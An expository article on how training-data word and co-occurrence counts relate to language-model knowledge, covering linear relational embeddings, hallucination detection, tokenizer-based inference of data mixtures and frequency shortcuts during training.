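Co-occurrence counts are also related to how a model represents facts internally. As a model reads a sentence, each of its layers computes a list of numbers for every token. Call the list for "France" in one of the middle layers s, and the list in the last layer from which the model predicts "Paris" o. Many complicated steps lie between the two. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found that a simple formula can often replace them:

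o ≈ Ws + b

W is a grid of numbers that multiplies s, and b is a list of numbers added to the result. The formula is called a linear relational embedding. The same W and b should work for every country, turning France into Paris and Japan into Tokyo. A different relation, such as a country's currency, needs its own W and b. Researchers calculate W by measuring how small changes in s affect o in eight examples and averaging the results. They usually have to scale W up because this method underestimates the size of the effect.

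Hernandez and colleagues tried this on 47 relations in GPT-J. For almost half of them, the formula's prediction matched the model's own more than 60% of the time. For others, such as the relation between companies and their chief executives, the two rarely matched. This rate of agreement is called the formula's faithfulness. A formula that reproduces the model's mistakes is still faithful, because it is compared with the model's predictions rather than with the truth.

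A second measure, causality, tests whether researchers can use the formula to change the model's answer. To make the model give Berlin as the capital of France, they take the output list for Berlin, o′, and work backwards to find the necessary change in s:

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

Suppose each list were a single number, with W = 2 and b = 1. If s is 3 for France, then o is 2 × 3 + 1 = 7. If the output for Berlin is 11, s has to increase by (11 − 7) / 2 = 2. The researchers would change s from 3 to 5, let the model continue and check whether it answered "Berlin". In a real model W has no reliable exact inverse, so they use an approximate one.

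The causality score is the share of such edits that succeed. Hernandez and colleagues count an edit as successful if the new answer becomes the model's top prediction. Merullo and colleagues use a slightly more lenient version as their main measure and report the strict one separately.

### How often a pair has to occur

Merullo and colleagues studied 24 factual relations in two OLMo models and GPT-J to find out why the formula works for some relations and not others. For the OLMo models, they used Batch Search to count how often each subject and object had appeared in the same training sequence by each of eight points in training, from 41 billion tokens to 2 trillion. They averaged the counts over all the pairs in each relation and compared that average with the relation's causality score.

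The correlation with causality was 0.82 for co-occurrence counts, 0.66 for counts of the subject alone and 0.59 for counts of the object alone. A table of single-word counts would therefore have helped somewhat to predict which relations the formula fits, but clearly less than a table of co-occurrence counts.

Nearly every relation had a causality score above 0.9 if its average co-occurrence count exceeded a threshold of about 1,000 in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. It made little difference when in training a relation reached the threshold. Relations whose pairs occurred often enough in the first 41 billion tokens, very early in training, generally had high scores by then.

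The thresholds apply to the average co-occurrence count for a relation, so they don't mean that a model has learned a fact once the two names appear together 1,000 times in its training data. If one pair in a relation occurs 1,990 times and the only other pair occurs 10 times, the average is 1,000. Some relations had high scores even though their averages were well below the threshold. The smallest model needed the most examples, but three models are too few to establish a rule about size, especially as GPT-J had a different corpus and counting method.

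The formula can also fail for facts that a model recalls well. When asked which constellation a star belongs to, OLMo-7B was right 84% of the time given five examples, yet the causality score was only 44%. Each star and its constellation occurred together only about 21 times on average in the whole corpus, so the model evidently didn't need thousands of co-occurrences to answer these questions.

Merullo and colleagues do not establish how the model does this. It may rely partly on star names that indicate the constellation. One star in the dataset is "rho01 Cnc", and "Cnc" is the astronomers' abbreviation for Cancer. A model that had learned the abbreviations could identify such a star's constellation without having seen the star's name in training. If so, a low co-occurrence count is a poor guide to accuracy whenever the answer can be worked out from the question.

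Co-occurrence counts are also less suitable for general knowledge than for facts about named things. For eight commonsense relations, the correlation with causality was only 0.42. One of these relations links tasks to the people who do them, and writers can describe a historian's work in many ways without using the dataset's phrase "researching history".

Merullo and colleagues say they cannot draw causal conclusions because that would require retraining models on altered text. Their results are still useful for estimating counts that developers keep secret, which they also tried to do.

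### A different order in Olmo 3

The most recent test produced a different order. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) counted names in the training text of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model and compared the counts with the formula's faithfulness for 28 relations. The table shows their results beside the earlier ones.

| Count | Correlation with causality, OLMo models | Rank correlation with faithfulness, Olmo 3 7B |
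|---|---|---|
| Subject and object together | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| Subject alone | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Object alone | 0.59 | 0.57 |

In Olmo 3, the best of these three predictors was how often the answer occurs, regardless of the subject. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier study, because a formula can score high on faithfulness by always returning the same common token. When Rohweder and colleagues asked which university a person had attended, the model's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people. A formula that always returned "University" would therefore match the model about 59% of the time, which is the score they report for this relation. Common answers make such matches more likely, which would favour counts of the answer. Merullo and colleagues preferred causality partly to avoid this problem.

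The two studies also counted co-occurrences differently. Rohweder and colleagues counted every document that contained both names, however far apart they were, and didn't look for alternative names. They call these results exploratory, and with only 28 relations, the difference between 0.57 and 0.46 could easily be due to chance. Still, the result is a reason not to treat 0.82 as typical.

Both figures are lower than the correlation of 0.74 between faithfulness and a measure that uses no counts. For this measure, Rohweder and colleagues gave the model a subject followed by "is known for" and examined how strongly its internal state pointed to the answer the model gives when asked for the fact, whether right or wrong. A country's capital is one of the first things that text about the country tends to mention, while an actor's father usually isn't among the first things mentioned about the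 actor. A co-occurrence count captures some of this difference, but it gives a passing mention the same weight as an article's opening sentence.

The researchers also tested the formula on 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, and for which the model named both cities correctly. The formula found only 12 of the capitals. It did better on the nine countries from the original dataset than on the 13 that the researchers had added, which appear less often in text. For Morocco and Ivory Coast, it returned Paris.

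### Using counts to predict false answers

If models are less accurate on rare facts, a low count might be a sign that an answer is false. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, using two models trained on RedPajama. They built a suffix array over 1.3 trillion tokens of the corpus and counted sequences of one to five tokens from the questions, along with key phrases and the models' answers.

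The counts were weak predictors by themselves. The researchers measured how well they predicted using AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Counts for the wording of a question reached about 0.6 on the two benchmarks that test general knowledge. On CoQA, where the model finds the answer in a passage, they were no better than chance. The model's own confidence (the average log-probability of the tokens in its answer) was a better predictor on all three benchmarks.

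Zhang, Gotti and colleagues then trained programs to separate true answers from false ones, using either the model's confidence alone or a larger set of measures that included the counts. Half the answers were false, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. These are the results for the larger model with raw counts.

| Benchmark | Program | Confidence alone | With counts added |
|---|---|---|---|
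| TriviaQA | Small decision tree | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| TriviaQA | Neural network | 77.6% | 78.1% |
| NQ-Open | Small decision tree | 58.8% | 72.7% |
| NQ-Open | Neural network | 54.6% | 58.8% |
| CoQA | Small decision tree | 71.2% | 72.8% |
| CoQA | Neural network | 70.7% | 70.4% |

Only one of these gains is large, and it is less impressive than it looks. On NQ-Open, a simple cutoff on the model's confidence was right 64.2% of the time, more often than the decision tree with the same information. Results on this benchmark also varied a lot between runs. When the researchers replaced the raw counts with a score based on n-gram probabilities, the tree's accuracy fell to 55.2%. That version did catch a group of failures in which the model had written "Q:" instead of an answer, but these can be found without a trillion-token index.

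The small gains may not all come from the counts. The larger set of measures also included the probability the model assigned to the question, and the study includes no version that adds this probability without the counts.

The weak result is partly due to what the researchers counted. Short sequences occur in all kinds of text, while longer ones are often missing from the corpus. Of the five-token sequences in the NQ-Open questions, 44.4% never occur there, including some from ordinary sentences. The study did not count how often the subject of a question occurs near the proposed answer.

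Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *QuCo-RAG*, did count such pairs, and got better results. Their system decides when a model should look something up in Wikipedia, using live searches of the 4-trillion-token corpus behind OLMo 2. It makes two checks:

1. Before the model answers, the system looks up how often the names in the question occur. If the average is below 1,000, it retrieves some relevant text first.
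2. After each sentence, it extracts the claims and checks whether the two names in each one ever occur within 1,000 tokens of each other. If they don't, it retrieves text and has the model write the sentence again.

In one example, a model wrongly named Mario Camerini as the director of a film. The model assigned the name a high probability, but his name never appears near the film's title in the corpus, so the second check caught the error.

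On 1,000 questions that require combining several facts, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model was right 20.1% of the time without retrieval and 32.7% with this system. The best competing method reached 25.3%. Accuracy fell to 30.2% without the check on single names and to 27.6% without the check on pairs. The pair check therefore helped more, though probably partly because it led the system to look things up more often.

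A count of zero is more informative here than a positive count. The names of Dante's rival poets may well appear with "Florence" many times, whether or not any of them was born there. But a zero count doesn't prove an error, since the corpus may use another name, such as "NYC" for New York City. Min and colleagues accept such false alarms because an unnecessary search takes little effort. The same rule would be unsuitable for automatically judging a claim false.

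### Publishing counts for pairs

A ranked word list does not include co-occurrence counts. Even accurate separate counts for "Dante" and "Florence" do not show how many documents mention both. A report of only single-word frequencies would therefore leave out the statistic most closely related to factual knowledge in most of these studies.

Publishing a count for every pair of entities is not practical. The Wikipedia text that Gottesman and colleagues used mentions more than 7 million entities, which can form about 24.5 trillion pairs. At four bytes per count, the table would take up 98 terabytes, more than a hundred times as much as the main n-gram table for Dolma 3. Most pairs never occur together, so a developer could save a lot of space by leaving them out, and readers could treat a missing pair as a zero. The table would still have to include rare pairs, because the check that Min and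 colleagues use depends on telling them apart from pairs that never occur.

Search access avoids the problem, because the service only has to count the pairs that someone asks about. But it raises a privacy concern that counts of single words mostly don't. A count for a private person's name and the name of a disease could reveal something about that person, even if both names are harmless on their own. The service might have to limit name searches to people who are already well known.

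Exact searches also miss many mentions. A search for "Buffalo Bills" doesn't find a passage that calls the football team "the Bills", but adding every known alias brings in too much unrelated text. In tests by Gottesman and colleagues, only 27% of the passages found by a case-insensitive alias search were correct, compared with more than 97% for their entity links. But creating those links for 3.6 billion tokens took eight powerful graphics processors five days. At that rate, the same processors would need more than 20 years for Olmo 3's pretraining corpus.

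Simpler entity linking takes much less computation. Kandpal and colleagues have released their entity data for five corpora, including The Pile and C4. Given a list of the documents that mention each entity, anyone can count the documents that mention both entities in a pair by comparing their lists. These lists take far less space than a table of pairs and can be published without the text, though they show which names appear together in each document.

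A developer that didn't want to release even this much could publish counts for a fixed set of well-known facts, such as every country with its capital, currency and languages. Rohweder and colleagues used about 1,200 processor-core hours to count their study's names in Olmo 3's training text, which is less than two days on a 32-core machine.

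## Estimating frequencies that developers have not published

Outsiders can estimate word frequencies in a model's training data by counting words in public text, studying the model's tokenizer, or measuring how the model represents names internally. These methods work fairly well for common words and for the shares of different languages, but badly for rare names. If outsiders could estimate all the frequencies accurately, developers would hardly need to publish them, and keeping them secret would protect very little.

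### General word lists

The best substitute for an unpublished training corpus is a copy of its sources. Zhou and colleagues reconstructed the word counts for BERT's training data this way. If a developer doesn't name its sources, researchers often use a general frequency list such as wordfreq, a free database by Robyn Speer that covers more than 40 languages.

According to its documentation, Speer's *wordfreq* database combines up to eight kinds of text, including Wikipedia, subtitles, news, books, web pages and social media. For each word, it discards the highest and lowest frequencies and averages the rest. It then rescales the list so that the frequencies add up to 1. Suppose a word occurs 2, 3, 4, 5 and 60 times per million words in five sources. Its combined frequency before rescaling would be 4 per million, while a plain average would be 14.8.

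Discarding the extremes reduces the influence of any one source. ConceptNet's *wordfreq 1.5*, a collection of blog posts about the database, gives examples of how a single source can distort frequencies. In Google Books, "propranolol", a heart drug, is ten times as common as "lol". On Twitter, the ram emoji once looked extremely common because One Direction fans had retweeted a post containing a long row of them.

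This is a sensible way to measure English in general, but it smooths out the oddities of any one model's corpus. If a developer had trained its model only on the fifth source in the example, the word would be 15 times as frequent in the training data as in the list. The list also gives the same frequencies for every model, so nobody can use it to compare two companies' training data.

Speer's program has other gaps that matter for the tests in earlier sections. It does not store a separate frequency for every number, but estimates it from the number of digits, the first digit and whether the number looks like a year. It therefore gives 23 and 24 the same frequency, although GPT-J multiplied much better with 24. It estimates a phrase's frequency from those of its separate words, assuming that they often occur together, which puts "owl-flavored" at about two per million words. The larger lists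 leave out words that occur less than once per 100 million words. In a corpus of a trillion words, a name could occur almost 10,000 times and still fall below that limit.

Speer no longer updates wordfreq, whose data ends in about 2021. In her 2024 notice, *Why wordfreq will not be updated*, she writes, "I don't think anyone has reliable information about post-2021 language usage by humans." Generated text has distorted word frequencies on the web, and she cites a report that ChatGPT's frequent use of "delve" made the word about ten times as common. Twitter, now X, stopped offering its raw data, and Reddit began to sell its archives at a price that Speer says only OpenAI will pay. She also doesn't want to do work that could benefit generative AI.

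If a model was trained on recent web pages, an estimate of its training counts should include the generated text on those pages. Its count for "delve", for example, should include the occurrences that ChatGPT wrote. A list that ends in 2021 gives too low a frequency for this word, and so would a perfect list of human usage.

General lists can still be good enough for some research. Momen and Zarrieß (2026), in *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, compared wordfreq with counts from The Pile for 15,155 metaphorical uses of words, which people had rated for novelty. They also used Pythia models, which EleutherAI trained on The Pile, to measure each word's surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives the word in its context. The table shows the rank correlations of a word's rarity with its novelty rating and with its surprisal.

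| Measure compared with rarity | Rarity in wordfreq | Rarity in The Pile |
|---|---|---|
| People's novelty ratings | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Surprisal, highest correlation among the eight finished models | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Surprisal, smallest model early in training | 0.89 | 0.95 |

wordfreq matches people slightly better, and The Pile matches the models slightly better. Momen and Zarrieß consider the differences small, at least for their task. A researcher who only needs to control for frequency across thousands of ordinary words could therefore use wordfreq without losing much.

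But a correlation over so many words is weak evidence about any one of them. If wordfreq gave the names of 20 African countries a tenth of their true frequency in a corpus, a correlation over 15,000 words would hardly change. Yet those are the errors that would matter most to someone using the list to look for underrepresented countries.

### The order of a tokenizer's merges

Many companies that keep their training data secret still publish their tokenizers, partly so that customers can estimate what a request will cost. Byte-pair encoding, a common method for building tokenizers, repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair, so the order of the merges shows which pairs were most frequent. The 52nd merge in GPT-4o's tokenizer joins a semicolon to a line break. This was the most common pair left in the tokenizer's training text after the first 51 merges, so that text must have contained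 a lot of code.

Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, used the whole order of merges to estimate how much of each kind of text a tokenizer's training data contained. Suppose the data consists only of English and code, and that samples of each contain these pairs, per 1,000 characters:

| Pair | English | Code | Mixture with a share *a* of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| two spaces | 0 | 40 | 40a |
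| "t" + "h" | 24 | 6 | 24 − 18a |
| "i" + "n" | 18 | 14 | 18 − 4a |

If the tokenizer joined the two spaces first, then "th" and then "in", the shares must satisfy two conditions:

- 40a ≥ 24 − 18a, so a is at least 41.4%
- 24 − 18a ≥ 18 − 4a, so a is at most 42.9%

Three merges are enough here to narrow the share of code to a range of 1.5 percentage points. These pairs have no characters in common, so joining one doesn't affect the counts of the others. In general, joining one pair does affect the counts of others. Joining "t" and "h", for example, leaves fewer separate pairs of "h" and "e", so Hayase and colleagues recount after each merge. They use up to 30,000 merges and, for commercial tokenizers, 116 categories of text. Their samples never match the developer's text exactly, so some of the conditions conflict. A program finds the shares that violate the conditions by the smallest total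 amount.

They tested the method on tokenizers that they had trained on known mixtures. The typical error, converted from the squared errors they report, was about 0.015 percentage points for mixtures of ten languages and about 1.3 points for mixtures of web pages, books, Wikipedia, academic papers and code, which share much more of their vocabulary. When they used Wikipedia samples to analyse tokenizers trained on web pages in ten languages, the error rose to about 1.7 points. This test is the most realistic because an outsider doesn't have the developer's text.

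"Data Mixture Inference" (Hayase et al., 2024) estimates that code made up 63% of the text used to train GPT-3.5's tokenizer and 57.5% for the tokenizer of the first two generations of Claude. It also estimates that the share of text in languages other than English rose from 3.2% for GPT-3.5's tokenizer to 39% for GPT-4o's.

These estimates describe the text that trained the tokenizer, which may differ from the text that trained the model. For the first Llama, the method estimated 23.1% books and 11.3% web pages. Meta reported that the model's own training data was 4.5% books and 82% text from the web collections Common Crawl and C4. Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer mostly on books because books use more standard vocabulary. That is plausible, but an outsider could not distinguish it from a large error in the estimate.

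An outsider could combine shares like these with public samples to estimate a word's frequency, as with the shares that Meta published for the first Llama. For a word that is common in code or in French, this estimate would be better than one from a general list. But the frequency of "Haiti" on web pages would still come from someone else's collection of pages, and the merge order wouldn't show whether the developer's filters had removed many of the pages that mention it.

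### What single tokens reveal

The vocabulary also contains evidence about particular datasets. Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, use a simplified model in which a string becomes a token only if its count reaches a threshold θ:

count in dataset D + count in the rest of the corpus ≥ θ

Suppose a string must occur 1,000 times to become a token, and a product name occurs 900 times in dataset D and 300 times in the rest of the data. The name becomes a token only if the developer used D. A word that occurs 50,000 times outside D becomes a token either way, so finding it in the vocabulary doesn't help determine whether the developer used D. Rare tokens are therefore the best evidence that a developer used a particular dataset.

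To apply this, Jain and colleagues train 8 to 20 tokenizers on different selections of datasets and measure how unusual the published tokenizer is compared with them. Their method performed better overall than an earlier one that needs 96 tokenizers, though not always when only 1% false alarms were allowed. They also tested defences such as leaving out low-count tokens and randomising the order of merges. At the vocabulary sizes that companies use, the method still did better than guessing against every defence they tested.

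Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, tried to estimate the frequencies of individual tokens. A tokenizer numbers tokens roughly in the order it creates them, so tokens with higher numbers tend to be rarer. The researchers trained tokenizers on public corpora, plotted each token's frequency against its number on logarithmic scales, and fitted upper and lower limits and a middle line. They could then use a token's number alone to estimate a range for its frequency in an unpublished corpus.

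A panel of experts classified 46.6% of GPT-4o's long Chinese tokens, those with more than two characters, as polluted. Most were phrases from gambling and pornography sites. GPT-4's older vocabulary had no polluted long Chinese tokens, and the share was 1% for Qwen's and 0.17% for DeepSeek-V3's. Researchers used the token for one adult performer's name and three related tokens to estimate that pages connected with her make up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data, though nobody outside OpenAI can check this figure.

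The 46.6% doesn't mean that almost half of the Chinese text was spam. A long phrase becomes a token if it occurs many times in exactly the same form, which happens much more often in spam than in ordinary writing. Zhang and colleagues found the same gambling phrase 67 times on one otherwise normal news page in the public corpus mC4.

A token's number can also be misleading because longer tokens may later absorb most of the token's occurrences, as probably happened to the fragment "Palestin" in ClimbMix.

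### Tokens that models hardly learned

Sometimes a string is common enough in the text used to build the tokenizer to become a token, but almost absent from the text used to train the model. The token is then under-trained, and the model may be unable to explain it or even copy it. Such tokens show that the two collections of text differ.

Zhang and colleagues asked models to repeat and explain polluted and normal Chinese tokens from GPT-4o's vocabulary. The table shows the percentages the models got right.

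| Model | Repeating normal tokens | Repeating polluted tokens | Explaining normal tokens | Explaining polluted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100.0 | 100.0 | 86.1 | 72.2 |
| GPT-4o | 96.0 | 54.2 | 88.0 | 43.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.7 | 51.7 | 90.2 | 46.2 |
| o4-mini | 92.6 | 36.8 | 91.4 | 39.7 |

GPT-4 Turbo uses the older vocabulary, which splits the same phrases into several shorter tokens. It repeats them perfectly, so the phrases themselves are not too difficult. The newer models have trouble with them because each phrase is a single token that was rare in at least some stages of their training.

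It is less clear which stages those were. OpenAI may have filtered out the spam after training the tokenizer. Zhang and colleagues think the spam remained in pretraining but was missing from post-training, because a model given one of these tokens tends to produce others like it, which suggests that it learned some of them together. Under either explanation, the estimate of 0.5% describes at best the tokenizer's text, and the model may have been trained on much less of the spam.

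If a developer releases a model's weights, outsiders can look for such tokens without prompting the model, because its final layer has a row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. OpenAI's *gpt oss*, the documentation for its open-weight models, describes the training data only as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. But Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, analysed the final-layer rows of the larger gpt-oss model and identified a Chinese token already known for causing strange output.

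In the same analysis of Google's Gemma 2 2B, the most tightly clustered group of tokens was English words spelled with the long s, a letter that printers used before the nineteenth century. Miyashita concludes that Google trained the model on a lot of digitised historical text. The text used to build the tokenizer must have contained many such words for them to become tokens. But a tight cluster shows only that the model treats the words alike, so it is poor evidence of how often they appeared in its training data.

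### Predicting counts from internal representations

Merullo and colleagues tried to estimate actual counts from the model itself. They had already found that the formula for relations such as the one between a country and its capital works better for names that often occur together, so they asked whether they could use the formula's quality to predict how often a name occurs.

They gave a random forest, a program that averages the predictions of 100 decision trees, several measurements for each fact. These included the model's accuracy, the probability it assigned to the right answer, and how well the formula reproduced and changed the model's answers. They trained the random forest on relations in OLMo-7B whose counts they knew, then tested it on a relation it had not seen. For about 70% of the answers, such as "The Beatles" for John Lennon's band, the predicted count was within a factor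 of ten of the true one. Without the measurements of the formula, that share was about 30 percentage points lower.

A factor of ten is a generous margin. If a name occurs 1,000 times, any prediction from 100 to 10,000 counts as correct. BERT's counts are 505,000 for India and 13,800 for Barbados, so predictions of 51,000 for India and 137,000 for Barbados would both pass, although they reverse the order of the two countries.

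For a model whose training data is secret, the program would have to learn from one model and make predictions for another. Merullo and colleagues tested this with OLMo-7B and GPT-J, adjusting for the amount of text each had trained on. The table shows the percentage of predictions within a factor of ten of the true frequency.

| Prediction based on | Answer's count, GPT-J | Answer's count, OLMo | Pair's count, GPT-J | Pair's count, OLMo |
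|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements of the formula | 65 | 49 | 76 | 68 |
| Probability and accuracy | 42 | 41 | 66 | 60 |
| The average count every time | 31 | 41 | 57 | 67 |

The method did well on single names in GPT-J, but in the other direction it was only 8 points better than always guessing the average, which is less than the variation between the researchers' runs. The high percentages for pairs are less impressive than they look, because most pair counts are close together, so the average is often a good guess.

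Individual predictions show how unstable the method is. These are for GPT-J, from a program trained on OLMo.

| Fact used | Name to be counted | Predicted count | True count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menangle Park is in Australia | Australia | 2,986,989 | 3,582,602 |
| Brazil's language is Portuguese | Portuguese | 845,406 | 561,005 |
| Prince William's mother | Princess Diana | 5,826 | 27,094 |
| Prince Harry's mother | Princess Diana | 131 | 27,094 |
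| Arcturus is in Boötes | Boötes | 974,550 | 2,817 |

The two predictions for Princess Diana differ by a factor of 44, although both estimate the same count. They evidently depend on how the model represents each son's connection to her, as well as on how often her name occurs. Averaging them wouldn't solve this, because their geometric mean is 874, still 31 times too low.

The study also doesn't compare the regression with counts from another model's public corpus. GPT-J and OLMo were both trained largely on English web text, so an outsider could count "Princess Diana" in OLMo's corpus, adjust for corpus size and use the result as an estimate for GPT-J. For well-known names, this would probably be more accurate than the regression. The regression would be more useful if it could detect where an unpublished corpus differs from public ones, but nobody has shown that it can.

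The method requires access to a model's internal states, so outsiders can't use it on models that companies offer only through an online service. It also works only for names that are answers to factual questions, which excludes most words in a frequency list. Merullo and colleagues advise against drawing strong conclusions from it without other evidence and suggest combining it with information from the tokenizer.

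### What secrecy still protects

A developer that publishes its tokenizer has already revealed part of its data mixture, which it might want to hide from competitors. They can estimate how much of the tokenizer's training text was code or Russian, and perhaps check whether that text included a particular dataset. Publishing ordinary word counts would make these estimates more accurate. A developer can prevent such estimates by keeping its tokenizer closed, as Anthropic did with Claude 3, but its customers then have no public tokenizer for estimating costs.

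Secrecy is much more effective at hiding the counts most useful to outsiders than at hiding the frequencies of common words. Outsiders cannot use a public list or tokenizer to find out how often a developer's corpus mentions Eswatini, how many documents link a rare disease to its treatment, or how many pages about gay people a filter removed. A report limited to the thousand most common English words would add little to what anyone can already estimate. To add more, the developer would have to include rare names and give figures from before and after filtering.

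## What counts leave out: evidence from controlled training

Suppose one corpus repeats the sentence "the dog bit the man" a million times, and another repeats "the man bit the dog" a million times. The two corpora have identical single-word counts, with two million occurrences of "the" and one million each of "dog", "bit" and "man". Their co-occurrence counts are also identical, with "dog" and "man" occurring together equally often in both. But models trained on them would learn opposite things about who bites whom.

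### Word order and denials

A table of word pairs would distinguish these two corpora, because "dog bit" occurs only in the first. But in ordinary text, word pairs are a poor guide to who did what. For example, "The dog that chased the man bit the postman" contains the pair "man bit", even though the dog did the biting.

Researchers make corpora like these on purpose. *Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* (2026) shuffles the words within sentences to different degrees, so that "the robot paints the cat" might become "robot the paints cat the". Word frequencies are the same in every version. *The Structural Sources of Verb Meaning Revisited* (2025) trains models on text with the words of each sentence scrambled, and on text that keeps the word order but swaps in unrelated words, as in "you can eat your one when it's built". The paper concludes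 that models learn what verbs mean partly from sentence structure, which word counts don't record.

A claim and its denial are even harder to tell apart by counting. "The bridge is safe" and "the bridge is not safe" differ by one very common word, and both add one to the co-occurrence count for "bridge" and "safe". Models may not distinguish them reliably either. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers trained models on synthetic documents that contained false claims and began with a disclaimer. The models still absorbed the claims, though the disclaimers weakened the effect for egregious ones. When asked directly, the same models easily recognised the documents as false.

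For plausible claims, a count that ignores the disclaimer could therefore be a better predictor of what a model learns than a careful reading of the text. This may not apply to real refutations, since an article that argues against a claim throughout is very different from one that asserts the claim with a disclaimer attached.

### Facts learned in one direction

Co-occurrence counts also ignore which name comes first. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse," in which models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fail to answer questions that start from B. A model that has learned that Alice's husband is Bob may be unable to name Bob's wife.

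The problem seems to be word order. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) tested this with controlled training data and found that models did understand inverse relations. Once the training data included both orders, accuracy was nearly the same in both directions. Some reversals aren't fair tests, however, because "B is A" doesn't always follow from "A is B", as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out. For example, "a mammal is a whale" doesn't follow from "a whale is a mammal".

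Researchers have reduced the failure but not eliminated it. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the fine-tuning data for a one-billion-parameter model and raised its success on reversed questions from almost zero to 50%. Diffusion language models, which fill in hidden words anywhere in a text instead of always predicting the next one, are less prone to the problem but still have it to some extent, according to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026).

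Suppose 5,000 documents name a film and then its little-known composer, and none names the composer first. The pair's count would be above all the thresholds that Merullo and colleagues found for facts, yet a model might be able to name the film's composer but not a film by that composer. A developer could partly fix this by publishing two counts for each pair, one for each order. Separate counts would matter less for famous facts, because a large corpus probably contains them in both orders.

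### From a frequency shortcut to the right answer

France occurs about 212 million times in the OLMo 2 pretraining corpus and Brazil about 67 million times, but Brazil has about 15 times the area. A model that picks the more frequent name as the larger country will therefore get this pair wrong. The strategy still has some value in general, since larger countries tend to appear more often in text (r = 0.62 on logarithmic scales).

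Chan and colleagues used such questions to find out when models rely on frequency. They trained models with 163 million parameters on about a billion tokens of ordinary text, mixed with varying amounts of text that compares countries correctly. At regular points in training, they fitted a formula to the models' choices:

log [ P(first) / P(second) ] = a + b · log(count₁ / count₂) + c · log(area₁ / area₂)

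Here a is a preference for the country named first or second, b is the influence of frequency, and c is the influence of the correct answer. To see which term mattered most, they left out one at a time and measured how much less accurately the formula predicted the choices.

| Share of comparison text | Frequency shortcut | Preference for a position | Correct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Peaks at step 200 | Lasts to the end | Never learned |
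| 0.01% | Peaks at step 200 | Lasts to the end | Never learned |
| 0.1% | Peaks at step 200 | Brief | From about step 2,500 |
| 1% | Peaks at step 200 | Absent | Within 1,000 steps |

When Chan and colleagues left a fifth of the country pairs out of the comparison text, a model still learned to compare those pairs about as well as the others, so the models did not simply memorise the comparisons.

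The frequency shortcut depended on how unevenly the ordinary text mentioned countries. When the researchers chose passages so that every country appeared about equally often, the shortcut became much weaker, and the models learned the correct comparison sooner. They acknowledge that choosing passages this way also changes the subject matter, for example by replacing American politics with tropical fruit in Madagascar.

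The same phases appear in much larger models. At the first public checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, frequency was the best predictor of the model's choices for 15 of 18 kinds of question, including eight of the nine that ask for the smaller, older or otherwise lesser item, where the more frequent name is usually wrong. The model began to compare country areas correctly after about 400 billion tokens, and the 13-billion version after about a trillion. The 1-billion and 7-billion versions never did. All four models trained on the same pretraining corpus, so a table of its word frequencies could not explain why only two learned the task.

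At the end of its main pretraining stage, even the largest model still chose whichever university the question named first for 37.2% of the pairs when asked which of two had more students. Chan and colleagues note that they changed the data only for the small models, so they have no causal evidence for the large ones.

### Successive n-gram phases

Michaelov and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary next-word prediction also shift away from single-word frequency and come to follow longer n-grams instead. The shift slows later in training. The pattern was much the same in transformers, the design behind most current language models, and in two other kinds of network.

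Word frequency, n-gram probability and similarity in meaning together predicted the models' word probabilities best when the influence of frequency peaked, explaining at least 86% of the variation in every model. They then explained less, especially in the largest models, as those models began to do well on benchmarks. But after the earliest steps of training, they always explained at least 50% of the variation in every model.

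The researchers predicted the behaviour of models trained on The Pile almost as well with counts from OpenWebText as with counts from The Pile itself, and the same was true in reverse. Outsiders therefore hardly need a developer's own counts to make such predictions.

### The current year, implied and stated

The right count can predict one behaviour well and a closely related one badly. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured in two ways which year a model treats as current. They gave it openings such as "In 1960 there" and checked whether it continued with a past-tense verb such as "was" or a present or future one such as "is" or "will". They took the first year for which the past tense becomes less likely as the year implied by the model's grammar. They also prompted the model to state the current year.

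For 13 base models, the implied year was on average within 0.85 years of the end of the training data. The researchers then compared the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 with counts from samples of the data used in its two pretraining stages.

| Measure | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Year implied by the model's verb tense | 2021 | 2023 |
| Year implied by counts of the exact phrase and a verb | 2020 | 2024 |
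| Year implied by counts of years and tenses in the same sentence | 2017 | 2023 |
| Year the model states | 2015 | 2011 |
| Most frequent year after "In" | 2008 | 2010 |

The counts of years together with verbs came close to the model's grammar, especially after the second stage. The most frequent year was a poor guide to both the model's grammar and the year it stated. It was close to the stated year only after the second stage, when the model's answers varied so much between prompts (a standard deviation of 15 years) that the match means little.

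After post-training, the model consistently gave the current year as 2023, the most frequent year in the post-training data. When van Adrichem and colleagues repeated this training with 200 added to the years, the model answered 2223. When they removed every example containing a number of 1,000 or more, it consistently answered 2021. Training the model to follow instructions was therefore enough to make its answers consistent, but the years in the post-training data determined which year it gave.

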